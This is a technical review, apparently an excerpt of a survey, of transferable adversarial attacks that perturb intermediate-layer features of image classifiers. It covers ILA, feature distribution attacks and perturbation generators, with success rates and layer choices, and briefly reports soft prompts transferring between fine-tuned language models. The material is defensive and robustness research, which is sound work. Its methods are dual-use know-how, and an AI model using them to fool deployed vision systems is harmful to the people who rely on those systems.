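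Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to vanishing gradients. In a deep network, the derivatives of the classification loss become extremely small by the time they reach the pixels, while those of a loss at an intermediate layer pass through fewer layers. The VGG-16 result fits this explanation, since that network's derivatives were several orders of magnitude larger than those of the deeper networks. But the attack uses only the signs of the derivatives, and shrinking them all doesn't change their signs. Small derivatives can therefore be only part of the explanation, unless they are so small that rounding errors affect their signs.

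If the objective is only a distance, the attack also can't start from x′ = x, because the distance there is zero and its derivatives give no direction. The attacker has to start from a slightly randomised image or, like Zhou and colleagues, add another term to the objective that provides the first step.

A second objective is to minimise the cosine similarity between the original and altered activations:

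cos = (F(x) · F(x′)) / (‖F(x)‖ × ‖F(x′)‖)

The dot in the numerator means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If two channels have activations (2, 1), doubling them to (4, 2) moves them a distance of 2.24 but leaves the cosine at 1. Swapping them to (1, 2) moves them only 1.41 but lowers the cosine to 0.8. Maximizing distance therefore favors the doubling, which may only make the network more certain of the same answer, while minimizing the cosine favors the swap. Zhang and colleagues use the cosine objective in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*.

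A third objective moves the features towards those of an image from another category. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, choose a photograph r of, say, an aeroplane and alter a dog photograph so as to minimise

‖F(r) − F(x′)‖

This gives the attack a direction from the first step and lets the attacker choose which wrong answer to aim for. For each picture in CIFAR-10, Inkawhich and colleagues picked another category at random, took 100 images from it, and used the one whose activations were furthest from those of the original picture.

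The images were crafted on a DenseNet-121 and tested on a ResNet-50, using only pictures that both networks had classified correctly. At a budget of about 18, the ResNet-50 misclassified 91.42% of the altered images; random guessing among the ten categories would be wrong 90% of the time. This was 7.4 percentage points more than with the best output attack. When only the chosen wrong category counted as success, the advantage over an output attack with momentum was 32.6 points. These figures are for the best layer tested, so they are somewhat optimistic for an attacker who has to pick a layer in advance.

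### The Intermediate Level Attack

The distance and cosine objectives reward any change in the features, whether or not it brings the network closer to a wrong answer. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, use an existing adversarial example to supply a direction. Their attack, known as ILA, works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary attack, such as ten steps of I-FGSM, on the substitute.
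2. Subtract the original image's activations at the attacked layer from those of the adversarial example. The difference is the guide, v.
3. Return to the original image and alter it again, this time maximising v · (F(x″) − F(x)), where x″ is the new image.
4. Clip to the budget after each step and stop after ten steps.

Maximising this product is the same as maximising the projection of the new shift onto the guide, which is how far the shift extends in the guide's direction. Suppose the layer has two activations and the guide is (3, 4), which has length 5. The shifts (6, 8) and (10, 0) both have length 10, but the projection of (6, 8) is (3 × 6 + 4 × 8) / 5 = 10, while that of (10, 0) is (3 × 10 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 6. The plain distance objective gives both shifts the same score, but ILA gives (6, 8) a higher score because it points in the same direction as the guide.

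Huang and colleagues assume that the first attack's direction is imperfect but useful, since it transfers far better than random noise. Larger perturbations generally transfer better. The budget limits how much the pixels can change but doesn't directly limit the shift at an intermediate layer. ILA therefore accepts some deviation from the first attack's direction in exchange for a larger shift at that layer.

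The table shows the percentage accuracy of four networks trained on CIFAR-10 after the attack. All were about 95% accurate on unaltered images, and the budget was about 4.

| Network | I-FGSM, 20 steps | I-FGSM, 10 steps, then ILA, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (substitute) | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| SENet-18 | 44.4 | 27.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.8 | 27.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6 | 35.8 |

ILA made the attack slightly weaker on the substitute and much stronger on the other three networks, as expected if it reduces overfitting. On ImageNet, with Inception-v3 as the substitute, it also improved on the attack of Zhou and colleagues, lowering the accuracy of Inception-v4 from 21.5% to 16.3%. Huang and colleagues wrote their own version of the earlier attack because its code was unavailable.

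ILA works better with a better guide. Huang and colleagues built perturbations that fooled all four CIFAR-10 networks at once and used them as guides. ILA then transferred substantially better, especially from early layers. A real attacker couldn't do this, because building such a guide requires access to the targets, but the result confirms that the direction of the shift matters as well as its size.

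ILA also has a flexible version, which treats size and direction separately. It maximises

α × ‖shift‖ / ‖v‖ + cos(shift, v)

where a larger α favours size. With α = 3 and the same guide, the shift (6, 8) scores 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, and the longer shift (12, 0) scores 3 × 2.4 + 0.6 = 7.8. The flexible version therefore prefers (12, 0), even though its projection is only 7.2. After tuning α for each target, this version lowered accuracy by only about one more point than the projection version. The cosine here compares two shifts, unlike the cosine objective above, which compares the activations themselves.

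In *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018) explain why an attacker would target an intermediate layer. They hypothesise that networks compute similar features up to some layer and then diverge, so an attacker should disturb the last layer whose features other networks still share.

### Several guides, or a smaller shift

ILA uses only the final result of the first attack, while *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) uses the result of every step. For each step, the method records the shift at the attacked layer and the classification loss, then fits a linear regression that predicts the loss from the shift. The regression weights then replace the guide.

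A layer has far more activations than the attack has steps, so many sets of weights fit the data, and a penalty on large weights selects among them. With a very strong penalty, the guide points along the sum of the shifts, each multiplied by its loss. For example, if two steps produce shifts of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with losses of 1 and 3, the guide points along (1, 3). On CIFAR-100, this shortcut had an average success rate of 79.38%, compared with 79.55% for the best penalty tested. With a single guide, the method is identical to ILA.

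The same experiments show that a stronger first attack can be a worse guide. Running I-FGSM for more steps made its images transfer better, but ILA worked better with a guide from step 10 than with one from step 100. Li and colleagues take this to mean that early steps overfit less.

The 2023 paper, which has the same first author, changes how the attack controls the shift. It reports that ILA's shift deviates from its guide, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90, and that this weakens the attack. Smaller shifts exactly along the guide produced a higher loss on the target. For simplicity, the target in this experiment shared its lower layers with the substitute, which a real target would not.

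The alternative, perturbation decay, needs no separate guide. Write g for the layers above the attacked layer. The attack maximises

J(g(F(x) + (F(x′) − F(x)) / γ))

with γ of at least 2. In other words, it shrinks the shift before passing it to the upper layers and looks for an image that fools the substitute even so. If the image shifts the activations by (6, 8) and γ is 2, the upper layers receive a shift of only (3, 4). The finished image produces the full shift, twice as large and in the same direction. With γ = 1, this is an ordinary output attack. A very large γ doesn't work well, because the upper layers are not linear and a shift ten times as large needn't do ten times as much harm.

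Perturbation decay also addresses the problem with p − y. Because the upper layers receive a weakened shift, the substitute's predictions are less extreme and probably closer to the target's. Li and colleagues found that the two networks' derivatives with respect to the pixels stayed more similar than they did with I-FGSM.

They suggest that ILA has a similar advantage because its guide roughly follows the derivatives at the original image's activations, which the attack hasn't yet distorted. Their derivation uses a first-order approximation of the loss, which depends only on the part of the shift along the derivatives, so it doesn't show that the whole guide points in their direction.

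On ImageNet, against 13 target networks with a budget of 8, Li and colleagues measured an average success rate of 22.36% for I-FGSM, the plain iterative attack, and 46.99% for the method with several guides. Perturbation decay did about 10 points better than the best earlier method. An output attack that randomly transforms the image at each step did almost as well as the method with several guides, at 46.88%. So attacking an intermediate layer is one of several ways to reduce overfitting, and I-FGSM is a weak baseline for judging it.

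### Optimising each image or training a generator

The attacks described so far solve a new optimisation problem for every image, and the attacker needs the substitute's weights each time. With ten steps of I-FGSM and ten of ILA, an attacker who wants 10,000 adversarial images has to run the substitute forwards and backwards about 200,000 times.

A generator is a second network that learns to produce the perturbation. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, train one by maximising the distance between original and altered features at an intermediate layer of a pretrained classifier. In general form, the attacker chooses the generator's weights θ to maximise

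average over training images of D(F(x), F(clip(G_θ(x))))

where G_θ(x) is the generator's output for image x, clip enforces the budget and D is a measure of distance. Training changes only θ and leaves the classifier's weights fixed. Afterwards, the generator perturbs any new image in a single forward pass, so 10,000 images take 10,000 passes and no longer involve the substitute.

Iterative attacks and generators can both use distance or cosine similarity as the objective, and both can attack a layer or the output. An iterative attack can tailor the perturbation to one image, while a generator has to learn patterns that work across its whole training set. The generator's perturbations may therefore depend less on the peculiarities of single images, but it can still overfit the substitute network because all of its training signal comes from that network.

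Nakka and Salzmann say the perturbations transfer because they have similar effects on the mid-level features of corresponding filters in the target network. This is a stronger claim than transfer alone, because many channels in one network have no close counterpart in another.

### Can an attack on internal representations transfer?

In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues argued that attacks on the input can transfer, but attacks on a network's internal representations can do so only if a further condition holds, such as closely aligned representations. This seems to contradict the results above.

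The argument starts with two networks that give the same answer for every image. Suppose network A's first channel measures fur, its second measures leaves, and its score for "dog" equals the fur activation. Network B has the same channels in the opposite order and takes its dog score from the second. For a photograph with a fur activation of 6, an attacker who subtracts 5 from the first channel cuts A's dog score from 6 to 1. Subtracting 5 from B's first channel changes the leaf activation and leaves the dog score at 6. But if the attacker alters the pixels so that the fur disappears, both scores fall.

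In the general version, A's output is w · F(x), where w is a list of weights. Network B's activations are A's after a rotation, and B's weights compensate for the rotation. Adding a shift d to the activations changes A's output by w · d but B's by w · Qd, where Q is a matrix that represents the rotation. If the rotation is random and d is the most harmful shift of its size for A, the shift is as likely to help B as to harm it. The average size of the effect on B is about √(2 / (πH)) times the effect on A, where H is the number of activations. For 512 activations, this is about 3.5%.

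Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They took 20 images from one category and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to a chosen wrong category. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations of a chosen layer, which the remaining layers then processed as usual. Both kinds of perturbation worked on the networks used to craft them. On the other networks, the pixel perturbations worked about as well or slightly less well, while the activation perturbations almost always failed.

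The perturbations still failed to transfer when they had a larger budget or were crafted on up to seven networks at once, though those added at layer 1 occasionally transferred to some extent. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks' activations have diverged less at that depth, which fits the evidence that separately trained networks agree most in their early layers.

Their experiments with language models show what kind of alignment is enough for an attack to transfer. They optimised soft prompts, which are lists of numbers placed before the user's text that need not correspond to any words. These prompts transferred between fine-tuned versions of one model, whose activations had cosine similarities above 0.9. The prompts were overwhelmingly ineffective between independently developed models, where the similarity was below 0.05, even though some of these pairs had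 CKA scores as high as 0.99. CKA ignores rotations, so a high score doesn't show that adding the same numbers to both networks will have the same effect.

A feature-level attack of the kind described earlier changes only the image's pixels. It uses the substitute's activations to choose the change, and the target then computes its own activations from the altered image. In the example, an attack on A's first channel would look for an image with less fur, and B's second channel would respond to that image too. In Gupta and colleagues' mathematical model, any image that fools A also fools B, whichever objective produced it. They cite Nakka and Salzmann's work as earlier evidence of transfer between image classifiers.

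A feature-level attack changes only pixels, so it can also produce only the activation shifts that some image within the budget would cause. An attacker who edits activations directly can choose other combinations, which may exploit the substitute's particular arrangement of channels. Even a shift produced by changing pixels may have little effect on the target, because the two networks don't compute identical functions. This is especially likely if the target doesn't use the feature that the attack disturbed.

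Inkawhich and colleagues assume that the attack moves the features in the same or a similar direction in both networks. If "direction" refers to the individual channels, the attack could succeed even if that assumption is false, because the same altered dog photograph could move towards "aeroplane" along different channels in each network. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that two networks have matching channels. Testing whether the channels match would require recording the target network's activations as well as its predictions.

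## Which layer works best against another architecture?

An attacker who disturbs an intermediate layer of a substitute model must choose the layer without seeing the target model. In the simplest case, the target has a different architecture but learned the same categories as the substitute. Several groups have attacked layers one at a time to find which gives the best transfer.

The best layer depends partly on whether the attack is targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a label the attacker chose beforehand, such as "parachute" for a photograph of a goose.

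### Where the best layers are

Huang and colleagues tested different target layers for ILA, an attack that enlarges the feature shift of an existing adversarial image. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested different layers for an attack that weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the output.

The targeted comparisons come mainly from Inkawhich and colleagues. Their 2019 attack moves an image's features towards those of one picture from the chosen category. For their 2020 feature distribution attack, they trained a small classifier for each of ten ImageNet categories at each tested layer, using that layer's activations. The attack alters the image until the classifier for the chosen category identifies its features as belonging to that category. The best version also pushes the features away from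 those of the original image.

The table gives the layer from which each attack transferred best. The positions in blocks or layers are calculated from the networks' published structures.

| Study | Substitute and images | Budget | Goal | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 | Any wrong label | After 6 of 8 blocks |
| Same | DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 4 | Any wrong label | After 42 of 58 layers |
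| Same | GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | 4 | Any wrong label | After 2 of 9 blocks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16 | Any wrong label | Near the first of 11 blocks |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, 2019 | DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 18 | Chosen label | Late |
| Same | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 18 | Chosen label | Middle |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, 2020 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 16 | Chosen label | After 12 of 16 blocks |
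| Same | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 16 | Chosen label | After 42 of 58 layers |
| Same | VGG-19, ImageNet | 16 | Chosen label | After 14 of 16 convolutional layers |

The best layer always comes before the output, but its depth varies by architecture. Residual networks and DenseNets, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, tend to do best about three-quarters of the way up. GoogLeNet and Inception-v3, related designs that run filters of several sizes side by side, do best much earlier.

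Zhang and colleagues attacked six stages of Inception-v3. Attacks on the deep stages, Mix6a and Mix7a, worked best on Inception-v3 itself, while attacks on Mix4a and Mix5b transferred best to other networks. The researchers call Mix4a and Mix5b middle layers, although Mix5b is Inception-v3's first Inception block. They believe that shallow features influence the output too little and that attacks on deep features overfit the network used to craft them. The attack on Mix5b fooled Inception-v3 98.1% of the time, Inception-v4 85.0% and a 152-layer residual network 77.1%. An output attack with momentum fooled them 100.0%, 41.1% and 32.7%, respectively.

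Huang and colleagues, using a different objective, also attacked Inception-v3 just before its first Inception block, which supports choosing an early layer for this network. For the 152-layer residual network, Zhang and colleagues attacked the end of the second of four groups, after only 11 of 50 blocks, but they published a layer comparison only for Inception-v3.

The 2020 study of targeted attacks left out the first eight convolutional layers of VGG-19 because disturbing them had very little effect on classification in earlier tests. In ResNet-50, the first layer tested came after four of the 16 blocks. Those comparisons therefore can't rule out a good untargeted attack from a very early layer.

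### Any wrong label or a chosen one

Attacking a layer can make another architecture misclassify many images but rarely give them the label the attacker chose. In 2019, Inkawhich and colleagues crafted adversarial images on a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet and tested them on a ResNet-50. At the best layer, the ResNet-50 misclassified 80.58% of the images, compared with 47.75% for an output attack with momentum. But it gave the chosen label for only 2.57%, hardly more than the 2.25% for the output attack.

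The same method worked far better on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-50 gave the chosen label to 75.13% of images made using a late layer of the DenseNet-121, and to 55.64% of those made using a middle layer of VGG-19. The output attack's rates were 42.53% with the DenseNet-121 and 37.72% with VGG-19. ImageNet has a hundred times as many categories, and a single picture may be a poor guide to where a category lies in feature space. The paper suggests aiming for the centre of several pictures instead.

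The feature distribution attack, which uses many training images to describe the chosen category, was much more successful. In a test with all 1,000 ImageNet categories, images crafted on the DenseNet-121 made a ResNet-50 give the chosen label 30.9% of the time, against 2.2% for an output attack with momentum. A version that also moved features away from the original category raised the error rate from 81.7% to 91.9%, but lowered the rate of chosen labels from 30.9% to 23.4%.

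To see why early layers are worse for targeted attacks, Inkawhich and colleagues measured "disruption", which is how much an attack raises the small classifier's probability for the chosen category at each layer of both networks. Attacks on an early layer raised this probability mostly in early layers, and the effect faded in later ones. The images still caused many errors, so the perturbation did affect the later layers, but it did not consistently lead to the chosen category.

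Attacks on the substitute's last layers caused high disruption in those layers, but not necessarily in the target's last layers. The most transferable attacks caused high disruption throughout both networks.

The same paper tested untargeted versions against a VGG-19 at smaller budgets. The best attack caused errors in 37% of images at a budget of 4 and 79% at a budget of 8, which was 9 and 27 percentage points above the best output attack. The best layers for targeted attacks also did well here, so an attacker who only wants to cause errors seems to have a wider choice of layers.

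### Choosing a layer with the substitute alone

Huang and colleagues looked for a way to choose the layer without testing on any other network. They compare the size of two shifts, one from an ordinary attack and one from ILA, at every layer of the substitute:

disturbance at layer l = ‖F_l(x″) − F_l(x)‖ / ‖F_l(x′) − F_l(x)‖

Here x is the original image, x′ is the result of the ordinary attack, x″ is the result of ILA, and F_l gives the activations of layer l. If the ordinary attack shifts a layer by a length of 10 and ILA shifts it by 15, the disturbance is 1.5. The procedure is as follows:

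1. Run the ordinary attack once.
2. Run ILA separately for each candidate layer.
3. For each run, plot the disturbance at every layer of the substitute. The curve usually peaks at the layer that ILA attacked.
4. Choose the latest layer for which the curve still has such a peak.

A peak means that ILA pushed the features further than the ordinary attack had. ILA has less room to do this near the output, because the ordinary attack has already optimised the result there.

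With I-FGSM as the ordinary attack, this rule picked the best layer for ResNet-18, SENet-18 and DenseNet-121 against all three of the other networks. For GoogLeNet, it picked the layer after the eighth of the nine Inception blocks, but the best layer was after the second. The attack was only slightly weaker as a result. The three targets' accuracies after attack were 34.0%, 33.1% and 28.7% with the chosen layer, and 32.7%, 31.8% and 28.1% with the best one. GoogLeNet evidently has good layers at very different depths.

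The chosen layer fell furthest short of the best one when the ordinary attack was Carlini-Wagner, another method that works on the output. With GoogLeNet as the substitute, DenseNet-121's accuracy after attack was 58.3% with the chosen layer and 51.0% with the best one. Every percentage in this set of results is a multiple of 1/96, so the test probably used only 96 images, which would make the gap seven images.

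The best layer also depends on the ordinary attack. When Huang and colleagues started from FGSM instead of I-FGSM, the rule picked the final layer of ResNet-18. That layer worked best against SENet-18, but the second-to-last layer worked best against DenseNet-121 and the third-to-last against GoogLeNet. The differences were again small, with the chosen layer at most 1.3 points worse than the best.

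The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Huang and colleagues used the same CIFAR-10 networks to find the pattern and then to support the rule. They also identified the peaks from graphs, without a numerical threshold. Li and colleagues, whose method uses several steps of the first attack as a guide, found that their method and ILA worked best at the same layer, so the rule should suit both. In their comparisons, attacks on even the worst intermediate layer transferred better than the plain baseline, so choosing a poor layer seems to reduce the benefit of these methods without eliminating it.

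In the 2018 version of their paper, Huang and colleagues said they chose the latest peak because fewer layers above the attacked one can dampen the shift less. The 2019 version explains this choice more fully. ILA in effect treats the boundary between categories as a flat surface perpendicular to its guide. This approximation improves in the substitute's higher layers, because fewer nonlinear steps remain, and the guide's direction also gets closer to one that fools several networks at once.

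In the last layers, overfitting outweighs these advantages. The substitute's boundary is flat at the final layer, but the boundary that many networks would agree on need not be. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding three layers to ResNet-18 just before its output. In one version the added layers were linear, and in the other a nonlinear function followed each of them. Attacks on late layers weakened less in the nonlinear version. This evidence comes from an intervention, but in only one network.

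### Borrowing a stand-in for the target

An attacker with two networks can use one as the substitute and the other as a stand-in for the target, test every layer on that pair, and then use the best layer against the real target. This works only if the best layer depends on the substitute and not on the target.

Inkawhich and colleagues found in both 2019 and 2020 that the curve of attack success against layer depth kept its shape when they changed the target network. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) reports a similar result for four substitute networks. Whichever network was the target, targeted attacks crafted on DenseNet-121 transferred better from deeper layers, while those crafted on Inception-v3, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 transferred best from middle layers.

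Huang and colleagues' FGSM results are a small exception. The targets in these comparisons were also mostly well-known convolutional networks trained on the same images as the substitute, so the substitute resembled the target in more ways than an attacker could count on.

The best layer for one architecture can also change with the training dataset, so a layer chosen by testing on one dataset may be a poor choice on another. For DenseNet-121, the 2019 attack transferred best from late layers on CIFAR-10 but from early and middle layers on ImageNet.

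### From data-specific to model-specific features

Inkawhich and colleagues suggest an explanation for the peak in their 2020 curves. They call features data-specific if they represent the images and categories of the task, and model-specific if they result from further processing that suits one particular network. They hypothesize that a classifier first builds data-specific features and then adapts them to its own output, and that targeted success peaks where this adaptation begins. Before that layer, the network hasn't fully formed the categories, and after it, the attack exploits details that the target doesn't share.

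They describe the idea as a possible extension of the 2014 result on general and specific features. That result was about reusing features for other categories, whereas here both networks classify the same categories.

One piece of evidence compares each layer with the substitute's final output. The ten small classifiers at a layer give scores for ten categories, which can be converted into probabilities p. The network's own scores for the same categories give probabilities q. The discrepancy between them is

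sum over categories of p × ln(p / q)

The discrepancy is 0 if a layer and the output agree exactly, and about 0.51 if the layer gives owl and goose 50% each while the output gives them 90% and 10%. The paper calls low discrepancy high "correlation". Averaged over 500 images, correlation was low in early layers and high in late ones. In all three substitutes, it began to rise sharply just after the layer that transferred best.

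Another measure is class separability. The researchers alter an image in tiny steps until a layer's classifier is, for instance, 99.9% confident that the image belongs to a given category. They count the steps needed to reach another category and subtract the steps needed to reach the image's own. If these took 40 and 5 steps, the separability would be 35. DenseNet-121 generally had the most separable features, and its targeted attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average at the best layer, compared with 18% for ResNet-50. VGG-19 had much less separable features, and its attacks succeeded only 2.3% of the time.

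These measurements fit the hypothesis, but they are correlational. Agreement between a layer and the output has to increase somewhere, because the last layer tested is the output itself. The researchers already knew the best layer when they looked for a change in the curve. The three networks also differ in depth, connections and much else, so the ranking by separability can't show that separability causes transfer.

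Their 2019 analysis also gave mixed results. It measured separability by the angles between feature maps. On CIFAR-10, the best layers to attack had well-separated categories, but the layer with the greatest separation wasn't always the best. On ImageNet, no layer of DenseNet-121 seemed to separate categories well, though the untargeted results were strong. The paper calls none of its findings on this question absolutely conclusive.

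A more direct test would be to train versions of one architecture in which the supposed change comes earlier or later, and check whether the best layer moves with it. Without such a test, it is hard to tell this explanation from Huang and colleagues', in which the flatness of the substitute's boundary explains the decline, because both predict much the same rise and fall. Both explanations could be true.

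### Attacking several layers at once

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, found that adding the output to a targeted attack increases transfer. This suggests that at least some of the layers after the peak hold features that aren't specific to one model. They extended the feature distribution attack to up to five equally weighted layers, and optionally added the substitute's classification loss for the chosen label.

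Testing every set of five layers would take too long, so they used a greedy search. They found the best single layer on 200 images, then the layer that added most to it, and so on up to five. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 each served as the stand-in target for the other. The table shows how often a VGG-16, which was not used in the search, gave the chosen label. The budget was 16, and each figure is an average over 75,000 attacks.

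| Layers attacked | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, with output loss | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121, with output loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 24.9% | 20.6% | 32.7% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 37.2% | 26.3% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 41.6% | 26.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 30.7% | 42.8% | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| 5 | 31.0% | 43.5% | 44.4% | 48.0% |

An attack on the output alone, with momentum, had success rates of 1.5% and 1.3%. The output loss is a poor objective by itself, but it helps when added to a feature-level attack. The paper attributes this benefit to the low correlation between the best single layer and the output. An image can have the chosen category's features at that layer without getting the chosen label even from the substitute model, and adding the output loss corrects this.

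The layers in the table come from a wide range of depths. For ResNet-50, the search picked the layer after 12 of the 16 blocks, then those after 7, 9, 13 and 6. For DenseNet-121, it picked layers 36, 18, 28, 50 and 16 of 58, in that order. The large jump from three to four layers in DenseNet-121 came from adding a late layer. Once the attack included that layer, adding the output loss raised success by only 3.6 points, compared with 15.8 before. The late layer and the output loss probably supply some of the same information.

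This makes the simplest version of the hypothesis hard to defend. Late features may work poorly when an attack uses them alone, yet still contain information about the categories that other networks share. Combining them with features from earlier layers may keep the attack from relying too much on details of the substitute model.

Again, whether the output loss helps depends on the goal. With ResNet-50 as the substitute and one attacked layer, adding it made VGG-16 predict the chosen label more often but lowered the overall error rate from 86.6% to 80.9%. With five attacked layers and no output loss, the error rate was 92.7%. Attacking more layers raised both rates here, though most of the increase in the error rate came from adding the second layer.

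The researchers also repeated the search with a ResNet-50 trained on 15 broad categories, such as "bird" and "boat", made from parts of ImageNet. The best single layer moved from after 12 of the 16 blocks to after 14. As in the comparison between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the best layer was later in the network with fewer categories. Perhaps networks that sort images into a few broad groups use similar features to distinguish them until later layers, but these experiments don't test that.

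### Transformers and the 2026 benchmark

There is little evidence on which block of a vision transformer to attack. Attacks designed for these networks often change how derivatives pass through the blocks instead of targeting one block's features. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) treats the attention weights, which set how much each patch draws on the others, as constants when calculating derivatives. It also updates only a random subset of patches at each step.

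*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023) reduces the variance of the gradients in the intermediate blocks. Its attack transferred better than an existing one that also reduces variance, and the paper cites this as evidence that reducing variance inside the network is effective. The result supports using the intermediate blocks but doesn't show which one works best.

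As a rough guess from Raghu and colleagues' similarity scores, a layer three-quarters of the way up a residual network would correspond to about block 5 of 12 in a transformer. But the most similar block isn't necessarily the best one to attack.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues sets a common default for the substitute, the budget and the number of steps, but not for the attacked layer. The parameters for each attack are in the accompanying code. If each feature-level attack runs at a single preset layer, a difference in success could come from the choice of layer as well as the objective. A ranking on ResNet-50, the default substitute, also wouldn't show whether the same layers suit Inception-v3, whose best layers were much earlier in the network in the comparisons above.

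## Which layer works best when the target's categories or task differ?

An attacker may not know what the target network recognises. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang and colleagues studied this case by giving the attacker only ImageNet and networks trained on it. They found that the best layer to attack depended on the kind of images the target classified. Other researchers have studied targets built on a public network and targets that locate objects instead of classifying images.

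### From ImageNet to seven other datasets

Zhang and colleagues trained a perturbation generator on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, using the cosine objective at one layer of the substitute. They used it to alter images from seven other datasets, with a perturbation budget of 10. Four of the datasets are coarse-grained. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 have broad categories such as "cat" and "ship", and SVHN has single digits from house numbers. The other three are fine-grained, with one covering 200 kinds of bird, one 196 models of car and one 100 types of aircraft. They tested one target network on each coarse-grained dataset and three on each fine-grained dataset.

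In the main experiments, they attacked the third pooling output in VGG-16 and VGG-19, and layers they considered comparable in ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. They also tested an earlier attack, CDA, which trains a generator of the same design against the substitute's output. The table gives the targets' average accuracy after each attack. Without an attack, the averages were 85.42% on the coarse-grained datasets and 90.85% on the fine-grained ones.

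| Substitute | Coarse-grained, output attack | Coarse-grained, intermediate layer | Fine-grained, output attack | Fine-grained, intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.97 | 59.94 | 69.94 | 51.07 |
| VGG-19 | 74.30 | 59.93 | 63.64 | 58.71 |
| ResNet-152 | 65.92 | 64.59 | 57.36 | 47.08 |
| DenseNet-169 | 65.14 | 66.73 | 61.91 | 29.23 |

Attacking an intermediate layer worked better than attacking the output in seven of the eight comparisons. The advantage was largest with DenseNet-169 against the fine-grained targets, but attacking the output worked slightly better when the same substitute was used against the coarse-grained targets. The coarse-grained averages also do not show a near failure on house numbers, where the target still classified 86% to 90% of the altered images correctly, compared with 96% of the originals.

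Zhang and colleagues then trained generators against different layers of each substitute. In general, shallow and middle layers transferred better to other datasets, and deep layers transferred better to other ImageNet networks. Their example is ResNet-152, whose 50 blocks form four groups of 3, 8, 36 and 3:

- Conv2_3, after the first 3 blocks, was better for attacking coarse-grained targets.
- Conv3_8, after 11 blocks, was better for attacking fine-grained targets.
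- Conv5_3, the last block, was better for attacking ImageNet networks.

They conclude that low-level features are more similar across datasets than high-level features, which are more specific to one dataset. The "middle" layer in this comparison is less than a quarter of the way through the network's blocks.

The paper shows this comparison as a graph of averages, and small differences between layers could be noise. When Zhang and colleagues trained the VGG-16 generator five more times with different random seeds, accuracy after attack had a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points on the coarse-grained targets and 0.7 to 1.9 points on the fine-grained ones.

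### What else separates the two groups of targets

The coarse-grained and fine-grained datasets differ in image size as well as categories. CIFAR and SVHN images are 32 pixels wide, STL-10 images are 96, and the fine-grained images are 448. A perturbation learned from a deeper layer may rely on large patterns that don't fit in a small image. If so, Conv2_3 would be the better choice for CIFAR because of the image size, regardless of the categories. Shrinking the bird photographs and retraining the bird classifiers on them would test this.

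The networks also scale their inputs differently. Before the first layer, each network subtracts a fixed average from every pixel value and divides by a fixed spread. The fine-grained networks use ImageNet's average and spread, and the coarse-grained ones don't. ImageNet's values are standard for networks that start from ImageNet weights, as fine-grained classifiers often do. If the fine-grained targets started that way, their middle layers may come partly from a network much like the substitute.

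Overfitting to the substitute model seems to be a large part of what limits transfer to fine-grained targets, but only a small part of what limits transfer to coarse-grained ones. Zhang and colleagues trained one generator against all four substitutes at once, which reduces overfitting to any one of them, and compared it with the generator trained against VGG-16 alone. With four substitutes instead of one, accuracy after attack fell from 52.99% to 29.15% on a bird classifier, but only from 57.38% to 54.96% on CIFAR-10.

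The source dataset matters too. With bird photographs in place of ImageNet and a bird classifier as the substitute, the CIFAR-10 network still classified 82.62% of the altered images correctly, compared with between 57% and 72% for ImageNet, depending on the substitute. The bird generator learned from only 5,794 images, so either the substitute's features or the small training set could have caused the difference.

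### Deep layers within ImageNet

For ImageNet targets, the last block did better than the early and middle ones, which is harder to explain. Per-image attacks on networks with the same categories usually transfer best from a layer well before the end, and for residual networks the best layer was about three-quarters of the way through.

Part of the difference may come from the averaging. In Zhang and colleagues' other results, the ImageNet averages cover seven networks, including the substitute, whose weights the attack used. If the layer comparison uses the same average, the deep layers' scores partly reflect their success at fooling the substitute. When the substitute is ResNet-152, the seven also include ResNet-50, a closely related network.

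The generator could also be responsible. It can't tailor its perturbations to single photographs as a per-image attack does, so it might overfit deep layers less. This is untested because none of these studies compared the two kinds of attack on the same layers with the same objective.

Architecture and loss may also explain the disagreement. A point three-quarters of the way up ResNet-152 is in the long third group, between the layers the paper names, so a peak there would be consistent with its examples. The studies that favoured earlier layers also used different losses from this generator's. A fair test would hold the network, layers and targets fixed, leave the substitute out of the average, and change one of these factors at a time.

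### Targets fine-tuned from a public encoder

Many engineers build a classifier by downloading an encoder, a network already trained to compute general-purpose features, and fine-tuning it on their own images. An attacker who knows which encoder they used can inspect it, even though the finished classifier and its training data are secret. The attack is easier than in the previous setting because the target was fine-tuned from the encoder that the attacker uses as a substitute.

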